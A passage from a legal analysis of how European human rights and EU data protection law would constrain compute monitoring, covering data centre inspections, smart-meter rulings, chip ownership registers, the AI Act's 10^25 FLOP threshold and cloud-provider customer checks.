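8. **Review afterwards.** Anyone who suspected unlawful monitoring should be able to complain to an independent body with binding powers, without first proving that it had happened. Sweden's government said that the inspectorate had made 141 checks for individuals between 2009 and 2018 and found no improper collection. The Court was not reassured, because complainants learned only that a check had taken place. A compute tribunal would have to give reasons, if necessary to a security-cleared lawyer.

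Openly reporting the largest customers might require less than the eight points. The Court's requirements are strict partly because people cannot challenge surveillance they do not know about, but a company can go to court at once if it knows that its provider must report it. On the other hand, meeting all eight points might not be enough for a register that kept detailed records on every individual customer, because *Škoberne* suggests that the Court would object to the retention itself.

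The authority might also try to get records from abroad, since many of the largest cloud companies are American. In *Big Brother Watch*, a majority of 12 to 5 accepted Britain's system for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies, even though no independent body had to approve each request. Pinto de Albuquerque pointed out that GCHQ needs independent approval to intercept a message between two Londoners as it leaves Britain, but can receive the same message without that approval if an American agency intercepts it at the other end of the cable. Requests for cloud customers' records could create the same gap.

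### Where the Convention is the main protection

Within the EU, the Convention matters most when a state does the monitoring itself. Estimating a data centre's activity from satellite images would probably not affect anyone's private life, and neither would a sealed government meter that recorded only a building's total activity. If an intelligence service secretly tapped a data centre's network connections to classify each customer's work, that would be much closer to bulk interception, and the Court would assess it against the eight points even if EU law did not apply.

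British courts no longer apply the EU Charter, so in Britain the Convention governs both kinds of monitoring. A British law requiring cloud companies to log every customer's jobs would therefore be tested against *Škoberne*, but not against the Luxembourg rulings it draws on. British data protection law would still apply, although Parliament can change it. In the Swedish case, Norway's government urged the Strasbourg judges not to borrow Luxembourg's "strict necessity" test, since many Convention countries are not in the EU.

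A win under the Convention also gives people less immediate protection than a win under EU law. Unlike national judges applying EU law, British judges applying the Convention cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible, but it remains in force until ministers or Parliament change it. A cloud company required by the Act to keep logs would have to continue in the meantime.

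The Strasbourg court is also slow. The first *Big Brother Watch* complaint dates from 2013 and the final judgment from 2021, and the Swedish foundation waited almost 13 years for its judgment. A compute-monitoring law passed today could operate for a decade before the Court ruled on it, and by then the chips, the thresholds and perhaps the law itself would have changed.

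## Company servers and premises: inspection cases

The surveillance cases mostly concerned people's calls and messages, but most large users of computing power are companies. An authority can also find out what a company computes by sending inspectors, without making anyone keep extra records. The European Court of Human Rights has a separate line of cases on company inspections, mostly by tax and competition inspectors.

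### How companies acquired a "home"

In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the Strasbourg court extended the protection of the "home" in Article 8 of the Convention to a lawyer's office, partly because the French text uses the broader word "domicile". It added that states might have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with private ones.

Ten years later it extended the protection to companies themselves. The case began in November 1985, when French inspectors looking for collusion in bids for roadworks entered 56 firms in one day and took several thousand documents. An ordinance of 1945 let them do this without a judge's authorisation. Some of the documents revealed illegal agreements on contracts that were not on the investigators' list, and three of the firms were eventually fined a total of 14 million francs, about €2.1 million.

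In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the Court found unanimously that France had violated Article 8. It held that the article could, in certain circumstances, protect a company's registered office, branches and other business premises. It accepted that France had good reason for a large simultaneous operation, since companies might otherwise hide the evidence. But the authorities alone had decided whether to inspect, how often, for how long and on what scale, with no warrant from a judge and no senior police officer present. The Court awarded each company €5,000 in damages but did not order France to refund the fines.

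### A copy of everything on a shared server

Three companies in Bergen, Norway, used a server that belonged to one of them, Kver. In January 2003 the tax office told another, Bernh Larsen Holding, that it would audit the company's accounts for 2001. In March 2004 the auditors demanded a copy of all the data on the server. Bernh Larsen offered them access and passwords but refused to provide the copy, because the server also held other companies' files and employees' private emails. Kver refused too, so the tax office announced an audit of Kver, which a higher authority later cancelled. The companies eventually handed over a backup tape, which the tax office kept sealed while they appealed. The tape contained 112,316 files, and only a small part of the data was relevant to the audit.

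The Court found no violation in *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), by five votes to two. It scrutinised the demand strictly because the tape contained everything on the server, but gave Norway more discretion than it would have had with an individual's files.

The court based its decision on the safeguards. Bernh Larsen had a year's notice of the audit, and the tape stayed sealed because the company complained. The companies could send a representative to watch the review, and the tax office had to return irrelevant documents and delete its copy afterwards. The companies had also contributed to the problem by mixing their files. Under Norwegian law, if companies sharing a server kept their files clearly separate, inspectors could access only the audited company's part.

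No employee had complained, so the Court did not decide whether the copy interfered with employees' private lives, but it let the companies rely on their own interest in protecting their staff's privacy.

The two dissenting judges thought Norwegian law let auditors review an archive but not take away a copy of it, and they saw no reason the auditors could not have read the files on the spot. The companies said that fewer than a tenth of on-site audits ended with inspectors taking electronic documents, which suggests reading them on the spot was usually enough. The government replied that Bernh Larsen had repeatedly failed to explain its dealings with the third company on the server. That is a good reason to audit the company thoroughly but a weaker reason to copy employees' emails.

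The Court has ruled against some mass copying. In 2007, French competition inspectors took employees' entire email accounts from two construction companies, including confidential correspondence with lawyers and documents unrelated to the investigation. According to Lexgo's report on the ruling, the Court found violations of Article 8 and the right to a fair trial.

### Why the Italian inspections failed

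Italian tax inspectors had fewer limits on their powers. Between 2018 and 2022 they visited twelve companies and one sole trader, mostly around Foggia and Bari. The local head of the tax authority or the revenue police authorised each visit, sometimes citing only the revenue police's own initiative as the reason. At one company, officers came on 18 days in about two months.

The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (February 2025) that Italy had violated Article 8. It found that the inspections had a basis in legislation, but that the legislation gave officials "unfettered discretion". Officials could enter business premises "at any time", and Italy's Court of Cassation had ruled that they did not have to give reasons. They could also take any document they considered relevant, even from years not under audit.

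Italy's finance ministry had published criteria for choosing whom to inspect, such as a company's size and its risk of non-compliance. The Strasbourg judges thought such criteria might be enough if they were binding, but under Italian law an inspection was lawful even if officials ignored them.

Companies also had no effective way to challenge an inspection. Tax courts could review an inspection only if it led to a tax demand, which might take years. The government could not show that any business had successfully used the civil courts, and the official who handled taxpayers' complaints could only make recommendations. The Court took into account that states have more discretion over companies, that the inspectors could not use force and that collecting tax is important, but still ruled against Italy. Because it found the law inadequate, the Court did not decide whether the inspections were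 proportionate.

The Court followed this reasoning in *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (January 2026), where it found a systemic problem with the tax authority's access to bank data. The ruling could matter for compute monitoring because an authority might want similar access to cloud companies' customer records.

In *Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (March 2026), officers had searched two cars and the whole of a house, including the bedrooms, that was both a company's registered office and its owner's home. A public prosecutor had approved the search but did not have to give reasons, and the Court unanimously found a violation. A small provider renting out chips from a spare room could rely on that judgment.

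Italy changed its rules in 2025, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the change does not meet the Court's requirements.

### Companies under the EU Charter

The EU Court of Justice was slower to protect business premises. In *Hoechst* (1989), it held that the right to an inviolable home did not cover them, although companies were still protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. It accepted that the protection of the home could extend to business premises in *Roquette Frères*, six months after *Colas Est*.

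Data protection under Article 8 of the Charter is narrower. *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert*, decided in 2010, concerned EU rules that put the name of every farm subsidy recipient, and the amount received, on a public website. One challenger was a partnership named after two people. The Court held that a legal person can rely on Articles 7 and 8 in such a case only if its official name identifies a living person. It struck down the rules for individuals but upheld them for legal persons, which already have to publish more about themselves.

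On that reasoning, Example Robotics GmbH could not use data protection to stop an authority from publishing its total computing, while Weber Robotics GmbH might at least be able to raise the argument. The distinction is odd because the figure for a one-person company with an invented name can reveal just as much about its owner.

Company emails get more protection. Portugal's competition authority seized emails between employees and managers in three investigations, one of them into the price of Covid tests. A public prosecutor, but no judge, had approved the seizures. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), Article 7 protects such emails even if they are only about business. But an authority may seize them without a court's prior approval if the law strictly limits its powers and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards.

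In 2024 the Court generally required independent approval before police could access the data on a suspect's phone. VBB's *Dawn raids* (2025) explains that Advocate General Medina thought company inspections were different because inspectors look for business information and normally affect individuals only incidentally. The Court agreed that company inspections need less prior control, but made an exception for phones and computers that employees also use privately. If the data on such a device could reveal a lot about someone's private life, a court or independent body must approve access first.

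### Freedom to conduct a business, and trade secrets

Companies can also rely on Article 16 of the Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". This is one of the weaker rights, and in *Sky Österreich* (2013) the Court said that authorities may restrict it in many ways in the public interest. The Court upheld a rule that made a broadcaster let rivals show short extracts of its football matches and charge them no more than the cost of providing access.

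A duty to admit inspectors would therefore be unlikely to breach Article 16 by itself, but a requirement to run an expensive monitoring system might. The Court rejected the music-filtering orders described earlier partly because they would have forced companies to run a complicated, costly and permanent system at their own expense. A small cloud company that had to fit new monitoring hardware to every chip could make the same complaint.

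Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. The parameters of an unreleased model would normally qualify. But the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 mainly lets holders sue people who steal or misuse their secrets. It does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities in the public interest, so a developer could not turn inspectors away by calling its whole cluster a trade secret.

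A company could insist that inspectors keep what they learn confidential. In *Varec* (2008), a dispute over a contract for tank tracks, the Court of Justice treated the protection of business secrets as a general principle of EU law. It held that the body reviewing the contract award could withhold a bidder's secrets from a competitor.

The secrecy argument is strongest against copying. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, compared with the 41 gigabytes on the Norwegian tape, and anyone who obtained the file could run the model. If an authority's copy leaked, an inspection meant to make AI safer could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Inspectors would therefore need a very good reason to copy a model.

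### Inspectors with standing access to a data centre

Suppose a law gave an AI authority permanent access to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s. The authority's inspectors would have entry passes and a login to the software that assigns jobs to chips. One of these sites has 16,000 H100s. A single developer rents 12,000 of them, and 300 smaller customers share the rest.

The authority would have a decent argument for permanent access. At the rate used earlier, the developer's chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, so inspectors who came once a quarter could miss an entire training run. The developer could reply that sealed counters would record the computing between visits. If the counters were reliable, a court might well find permanent access unnecessary.

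The Strasbourg court allows tax inspectors wide powers partly because they check returns that taxpayers have to file. An authority monitoring computing power could claim similar powers if developers had to declare their large training runs. Without that duty, its inspections would look more like a general search for evidence.

*Italgomme* includes instructions on what Italy's law must contain, and a law on data centres could adapt them as follows.

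| What *Italgomme* requires | A possible rule for data centres |
|---|---|
| Binding conditions for entry | Four routine visits a year, and others only if power use or chip counts do not match a declaration |
| Reasons for each inspection | A written order naming the declaration or discrepancy that inspectors want to check |
| Information for the company by the start of the inspection | The reasons and scope, the right to professional help and the consequences of refusing |
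| Protection against indiscriminate access, or at least against keeping and using unrelated material | Inspectors may read chip counters and job schedules, but not customers' files, and must delete anything irrelevant |
| Effective court review, with a quick interim decision available before the inspection ends | A judge can suspend the inspection or seal disputed data, whatever the inspectors have found |

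Permanent access is hard to reconcile with the last row because the inspection never ends. The law could treat each visit or login as a separate inspection, with its own order and right of challenge. Continuous inspection under a treaty banning advanced AI would need a similar solution.

Inspectors usually would not need a judge's approval before an open visit to a company if the later review was effective. A warrant would be much safer if they could force their way in or seize machines, as the French raids show. They would need independent approval to search an engineer's phone if the engineer also used it privately and it could reveal a lot about its owner. If the authority monitored the site secretly, the eight safeguards for bulk surveillance would be a better guide than the tax cases.

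### Other customers' data

Norway could justify copying the whole server because the companies' files were mixed together. Cloud companies normally separate customers' files, so an authority investigating the developer would struggle to justify copying disks that also held the work of the 300 smaller customers.

The job schedule is harder to divide because it lists everyone's jobs. The provider could show inspectors only the developer's jobs, but the inspectors would then have to trust the provider's selection. In *Bernh Larsen*, the Court accepted that when files are mixed, auditors need not rely on a company's own account of which ones matter. The schedule could instead list jobs under codes, as in the two-store register.

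Smaller customers would also need to know that inspectors had copied their files. The Norwegian companies had offices in the same building and quickly learned about the tape, whereas a cloud customer in another country might never find out. The law should require someone to tell affected customers, and should require disputed copies to stay sealed until a court has ruled.

Some of the 300 would be individuals, and states have less discretion over their data than over a company's. Others might be companies that run chatbots and store their users' conversations. The EU Court makes an exception for privately used devices because of how much the data on them can reveal, and stored conversations can reveal at least as much. A court would probably want independent approval before inspectors opened those conversations, even though a company owned the disks.

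## Compulsory electricity meters and ownership registers

Sealed counters on AI chips could spare a data centre many inspections. Many European homes already have a similar device, a smart electricity meter that measures consumption and sends the readings to the grid operator. In November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that customers cannot insist on an older kind of meter, which is encouraging for governments that want compulsory metering of computing. An authority that collected such readings, or only a list of who owns the chips, would also have to decide who could see the information. The Court has twice ruled against ownership registers that anyone could search.

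### The customer who refused a smart meter

A customer of the Austrian grid operator Netz Niederösterreich refused to let the company into the house to replace a mechanical meter with a smart one. In July 2024 the regional court in St. Pölten asked the Court of Justice whether the operator had to supply a conventional meter instead. The Court answered on 5 November 2026, in *Netz Niederösterreich*, that EU law does not guarantee a right to keep the old meter, as Imperatrice (2026) explains in *Peut-on refuser un compteur comme Linky ?*. Customers have a legal duty to tolerate the new one.

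The Austrian judges had also asked about Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which normally requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their equipment or reads information from it. Websites ask about cookies because of this rule. If it covered meters, customers could have blocked many readings by withholding consent. The Court held that it did not apply. According to the lawyer Niko Härting (2026), in the podcast *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 200*, the Court reasoned that the readings reach the operator over the power grid, whose main purpose is to carry energy.

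Härting considers Article 5(3) a botched and outdated rule, but wonders whether smart fridges and connected cars now fall outside it too. They probably don't, because they usually send their data over the internet or a mobile network. The reasoning is debatable even for meters, since EU telecoms law treats electricity cables as a communications network to the extent they carry signals.

A counter in a data centre would probably report over the internet as well, so a government could not rely on the power grid argument. It could argue instead that the ePrivacy Directive lets states restrict Article 5 by law for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, but any restriction must still pass the usual test of necessity and proportionality. Even if Article 5(3) did not apply, the GDPR still would, as the 2020 ruling on hosting companies showed.

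The judgment also matters outside Austria. Estimbre (2026) writes in *Peut-on encore refuser le Linky ?* that it rules out one argument against France's Linky smart meter, whose opponents can already face charges of up to €65.70 a year before tax. A year earlier, the Bavarian court VG Regensburg had reached a similar result for water meters. Its *Urteil v. 26.11.2025* (2025) dismissed a challenge to an order allowing entry to install a water meter with a radio transmitter, finding that running such meters did not unlawfully interfere with the German constitutional right to control one's own data.

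These rulings suggest that judges see little wrong with compulsory metering itself, but they give less guidance on what the supplier may do with the readings. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported in *Gericht weist Smart-Meter-Rebellen in Schranken* (2026) that data protection questions remained open after the judgment, and that Gottfried Forsthuber, a lawyer for opponents of the meters, would continue the fight.

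### How often to read a meter

Daily totals give 365 numbers a year and show whether a household used more electricity than usual. Readings every 15 minutes give 35,040 numbers a year and also show roughly when people get up, leave the house and go to bed.

Under the Austrian rules in force when the dispute began, the meter recorded a value every 15 minutes and stored it for 60 days, but the operator normally collected only one value a day. An Advocate General examined these rules in an opinion of 11 December 2025. According to MLex's *Austrian law on smart meter data access conforms to GDPR* (2025), the opinion found them compatible with the GDPR and the Charter, provided the operator tells customers in advance the specific purpose for which it may take readings outside the normal daily interval.

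That is a fairly mild condition. Telling customers why the operator wants extra readings lets them challenge the reason, but it doesn't ensure that the reason is a good one. If the readings went to an enforcement authority, a court would probably also expect the law to limit the purposes and the number of people affected.

Some purposes need detailed readings. In an energy community, neighbours share electricity, for example from solar panels on a school roof. Eichberger (2025) calls 15-minute readings the basis of every such community in *15-Minuten-Werte als Basis jeder Energiegemeinschaft*. A daily total would not show whether a member used the power while the sun was shining or after dark. Members have chosen an arrangement that needs these readings, but their choice does not justify collecting them from neighbours who haven't joined.

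Austrian customers can also opt out of the more detailed readings. Their digital meter then sends readings only for billing, and the operator must disable the functions that can cut off or limit their supply. Friends of Energy's *Smart Meter*, an Austrian mailing on energy law, explains that opting out only restricts the digital meter and gives nobody a right to a mechanical one.

A court could treat computing the same way, accepting a counter on every chip in a large data centre while limiting how often anyone may read it. Opponents could reasonably object that a counter able to send detailed readings may start doing so after a software update. The law would have to set a minimum interval between readings, and an independent body would have to check the counter's settings.

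The robotics company's ten-day job on 2,000 H100s, from the first section, illustrates how much the interval matters.

| Interval | Typical reading during the job | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.9×10^23 FLOP | The company does a lot of computing |
| One day | 6.9×10^22 FLOP | When the job started and finished |
| 15 minutes | 7.2×10^20 FLOP | When the job crashed and how quickly the engineers restarted it |
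| One second | 8×10^17 FLOP | Patterns that may help to show what kind of model the company was training |

The last two rows raise privacy questions for individuals and mostly questions of business secrecy for companies. Even daily totals would show who never computes on Saturdays, though weekly totals would not.

A regulator looking for large training runs rarely needs frequent meter readings. The developer with 12,000 H100s would take 24 days to reach the AI Act's threshold, and a regulator with daily totals would know within about a day of that happening. Readings every 15 minutes would reveal it a few hours sooner, which matters only if the regulator intends to stop the run before it finishes. For small customers, a total every 90 days would be enough.

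Finer readings are more useful for telling training from inference. The law could let the regulator request them once a customer's total passed a stated amount, and customers could be told of this rule in advance. This would resemble the Austrian rules, under which coarse readings are the norm and finer ones need a specific reason.

### What the electricity comparison leaves out

Electricity suppliers use meters to charge the right amount, and grid operators use them to run the grid. A cloud company keeps billing records for much the same purpose, but a regulator's copy of those records is for finding people who may be breaking a rule.

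A closer comparison would be a law that sent every home's 15-minute readings to the police so they could look for cannabis farms, which use a lot of electricity for lighting. *VD and SR*, the insider-dealing case, suggests that the Court would not accept such a law, and nothing reported about *Netz Niederösterreich* suggests otherwise.

The Austrian opt-out would not work for compute either. The grid can function without detailed readings from a few reluctant households, but a developer hiding a forbidden training run would opt out. A compute law would have to protect small customers another way, such as by requiring no reports on customers below a threshold.

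In other respects the comparison favours the government. Almost everyone uses electricity at home, where privacy protection is strongest. Far fewer people rent AI chips, which are normally in a company's building. Installing a counter there is less intrusive than entering somebody's house to replace a meter. The difficulty arises when the readings leave the building and are used as evidence.

### Who may look up a company's owner

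People can use companies to hide their identity, so EU law requires states to keep registers of beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control a company. In 2018 the EU opened these registers to the public to help fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Anyone could see at least an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and extent of their interest in the company.

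Two challenges to public access to ownership registers arose in Luxembourg. One concerned the owner of a property company, known as WM, and the company Sovim brought the other. WM's company said that public access would expose him and his family to crimes such as kidnapping. On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim*, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the EU rule on public access invalid.

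The Court accepted that openness could help to prevent money laundering, but found public access to ownership data neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Under the previous rule, members of the public had to show a legitimate interest before they could see the data. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define, but the Court held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. It added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest, as do people who may be about to do business with a company. The EU wrote similar categories into a new law in 2024.

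The Court went further in *Jautiva*, decided on 3 September 2026. Latvia published details of all the shareholders in public limited companies, including people with tiny holdings, and 17 minority shareholders complained to the country's Constitutional Court. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the information published about individuals included their personal identification number or date of birth, details of an identity document, contact and email addresses, and the number and value of their shares. Anyone could download the whole list without giving their name.

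Latvia had three aims: to make business more transparent, to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and to help enforce sanctions. The Court thought that publishing minority shareholders' details did not appear to help with the first aim at all. It found that Latvia could pursue the other two by limiting access to people with a legitimate interest, and that another option for enforcing sanctions was to publish only the details of shareholders on a sanctions list.

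The judges considered the intrusion serious because the data could show how wealthy people were and what they invested in. They also stressed that once the data were public, anyone could keep them and pass them on. Advocate General Rimvydas Norkus had likewise advised against compulsory publication (MLex, *Shareholder data shouldn’t be public by obligation, EU court opinion says*, 2025).

Transparency campaigners dislike both rulings. The Tax Justice Network calls them a "weaponisation of privacy" and argues that owners accepted openness in return for limited liability, which protects them from their company's debts. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) describes the 2022 ruling as a serious setback for the EU's efforts against money laundering, because public registers helped to reveal who really owned a company.

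The campaigners have a good point about people who control companies, because outsiders sometimes find what officials miss and may not know what they are looking for until they have searched widely. Their argument is much weaker for someone with ten shares and no influence, whose email address and identity document number reveal nothing about who runs the company.

### A register of AI chips

Suppose an EU law created a register of every cluster with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size could reach the AI Act's threshold in about 290 days. The operator would have to report the following items, each of which the law would treat differently.

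| Information | Would the register record it? | Could everyone see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company, region and approximate number of chips | Yes | Yes |
| Exact address and chip serial numbers | Yes | No |
| People who control the company | Yes | No, but people with a legitimate interest could |
| Small shareholders | No | No |
| Engineer to contact in an emergency | Yes | No |
| Monthly computing total | Yes | Only as part of a national total |

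The ownership rulings help the government justify the second column. *WM and Sovim* ended general public access to the registers but left them in place, even though they cover owners with no link to crime. This support is only indirect, because the Court was not deciding whether such registers should exist. But a list of who controls which chips changes slowly and does not track anyone's daily behaviour, so it is much easier to defend than a log of what people do with them. The monthly total is the most sensitive item for the operator, and the government would have to justify it separately.

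The rulings set firmer limits in the third column. The Court found unrestricted access unnecessary even though Latvia's aims included preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A government might want to publish everything because AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a grave danger may justify giving an authority more information, but it doesn't follow that the authority's work requires every member of the public to have it.

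Publishing the first row would still be useful. Independent researchers could compare the list with satellite images or planning records to look for undeclared clusters. *WM and Sovim* and *Jautiva* would probably not prevent this, because the first row describes companies, not people. Security and business secrecy are better reasons for withholding some details, since a list of exact addresses and chip numbers would also help thieves and saboteurs.

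Most other users would need a reason to search the register. The regulator could search it for the purposes stated in the law, and a chip seller could check who controlled a new customer before shipping an order. A journalist investigating smuggled chips would also have a strong claim to see those names, but a rival developer curious about a competitor's owners would not.

The register should also prevent the bulk downloading that the Court criticised in Latvia. It could require users to identify themselves and could keep a record of their searches. That record would be sensitive, because a company that saw it could find out which journalists were investigating its owners. Independent inspectors should be able to check the record for abuse, but the companies should not see it.

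A lower threshold would change the balance. If the law covered every advanced chip, as it might under a ban on superintelligence, the register could include a researcher with one chip at home. The cluster's address would then be the researcher's home address, and even the first row of the table could identify a particular person. A state that wanted to record such small owners would need to explain what one chip could contribute to a dangerous training run, and it would have little reason to publish their names.

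## The AI Act threshold and customer checks by cloud providers

A register of chips shows who could carry out a large training run, but not who has done so. The EU's AI Act already covers the runs themselves. It requires developers to tell the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, with more than 10^25 FLOP. This duty has little effect on anyone's privacy, because developers report a fact about their own product. But the Commission relies on developers to come forward, and some researchers want cloud companies to check on them. Those checks would involve customers' data, so the retention rulings would be relevant.

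### What the AI Act asks of developers

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model below this threshold in that class because of its capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

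*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers often learn this before the model meets the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will cross it. A developer may argue that its model is exceptionally safe despite its size. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in this class while protecting trade secrets.

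*Article 55* obliges developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Few companies have these duties, partly because people who adapt someone else's model are subject to them only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

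### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model and request access to it, including its source code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

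So far the Office's first choice, according to the European Commission, is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve. The Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

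The Act also gives developers some protection. Its confidentiality rules cover information that authorities obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets. Authorities must also state the purpose of each request, which is similar to what the Strasbourg court wanted from Italy's tax inspectors.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The amendments postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold is also unchanged.

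The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did add some investigative powers. The AI Office can inspect the makers of certain AI systems, mainly where one company built both the system and the underlying model. Its officials can enter business premises and copy records. The Office can also order a company to retain any data needed to check compliance, but it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

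Such an order resembles a quick freeze more than blanket retention, because it applies to one supervised company. But the regulation does not require the Office to suspect a breach first. If an open-ended order made a chatbot company keep all its users' conversations, those users could make much the same complaint as telephone customers.

### Bank-style checks on cloud customers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission question developers, but does not mention the cloud companies that rent them chips. If a developer trained a large model and told nobody, the Commission might not know whom to question.

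*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States adapt the customer checks used in banking to cloud computing. A cloud company would convert each customer's billed chip-hours into FLOP, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to complete an identity check or lose access.

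The check might cover the customer company's proof of incorporation, its directors and a general description of what the computing was for. It might also cover the dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and owners. The cloud provider would keep these records and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim add that checks could prevent an AI system from renting chips for itself, since every customer would have to be a genuine legal entity.

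They argue that cloud companies already have the usage data, so the scheme "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective". That conclusion does not follow, at least in Europe. Reusing a billing total is a small intrusion, but a file of owners' home addresses and identity numbers is personal data, even if their banks have the same details. A legal duty to keep data can also interfere with rights even when the company would have collected it anyway.

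The high-risk profile is a bigger problem. Its possible factors include whether a customer's managers are affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern" and whether the customer's IP addresses come from such a country. The Court of Justice requires non-discriminatory criteria for automated analysis of telecom data, so a European court would probably be suspicious of a profile that treated a Chinese university post as a warning sign. A European law could avoid most of this problem by requiring providers to report customers based on how much computing they use.

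Heim and colleagues later proposed a wider role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, the companies would secure models against theft, verify what large customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. For most of these tasks, they would use data they already hold. Heim and colleagues also point out that the GDPR places fewer limits on data about companies than on data about individuals, which is the best legal argument for monitoring only very large customers.

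### What happened to the American rules

The United States briefly adopted both ideas. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for the customer checks in 2024.

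Biden's order has since been revoked (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). Customer checks also had an older basis. Egan and Heim describe a 2021 order in which President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify account holders to combat cyberattacks. Revoking Biden's order therefore ended its reporting duty for large training runs but did not, by itself, remove every basis for identity checks.

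### How many developers cross the threshold?

In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a threshold at the level of the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, to capture only a handful. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The number of developers is presumably smaller, since one company can make several of these models.

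A fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a developer whose largest training run is now a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 to 40 months. The Commission could respond by raising the threshold.

Even if the count grew to several hundred, it would be far smaller than the number of people the Data Retention Directive covered. This difference in scale is the main reason to expect courts to rule differently.

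### A reporting law, step by step

Suppose the EU required every company that rents out AI chips to report any customer that used 10^25 FLOP within 90 days. At the rate used throughout this report, that would take about 3,200 H100s running the whole time, or 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $14 million. The company would report the customer's name, a business contact, the total FLOP and the dates. The AI Office could use this information only to enforce the AI Act, and would have to delete it after two years unless the Office had opened a case.

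**Basis in law.** The rule would be public and fairly clear, but a cloud company bills for chip-hours, not FLOP. If it assumed that every H100 ran at peak speed, a customer would reach the limit with only 1,300 chips. The law should therefore fix the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP, or state the limit in chip-hours for each type of chip. The company would then also not need to measure how hard each customer's chips were working.

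The power to change the threshold needs limits too. Under the AI Act, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change by the Commission within three months. A reporting law could also set a minimum below which the Commission could not lower the threshold, so that a rule for a few large companies did not gradually extend to everyone.

The reports would serve a legitimate aim by helping to enforce a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. If the intrusion is as mild as it appears, the government would not need to show that this aim is among those the Court ranks as most important.

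**Suitability.** The reports would help to find developers who had failed to notify the Commission, but they would be imprecise. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer that just reached 10^25 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5×10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP. Another might have trained nothing and used all of it to answer chatbot users' questions. A report would justify asking the customer what it was doing, but would not be evidence of an offence.

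A developer could escape the checks by using 2,000 H100s for 145 days, which would reach 10^25 FLOP without exceeding about 6.2×10^24 in any 90 days. Companies that use their own data centres would also escape, because they would not be cloud customers. Heim and colleagues would count companies' internal use as well, and a European law should probably do the same, since it would look odd to monitor a start-up that rents chips but not a larger rival that owns them. These gaps would probably not make the checks fail this step, since the retention of phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland* passed it despite similar gaps.

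**Necessity** would be harder for the government to show. The AI Office already receives developers' own notifications and can question any developer it knows about. It also has a confidential whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that spends $14 million on chips has employees and investors, and some of them may talk. The government could answer that none of this reliably reveals an unknown developer.

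A milder version of the law might work nearly as well. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could ask for proof that a developer had notified the government before giving the developer access to the chips. A customer approaching the limit could show that proof or sign a statement that it was not training a model above the threshold. The cloud company would report only customers who did neither. Somebody hiding a training run might sign a false statement, so the AI Office would need to check a sample of these statements. But a court would want to know why the legislature had rejected this option.

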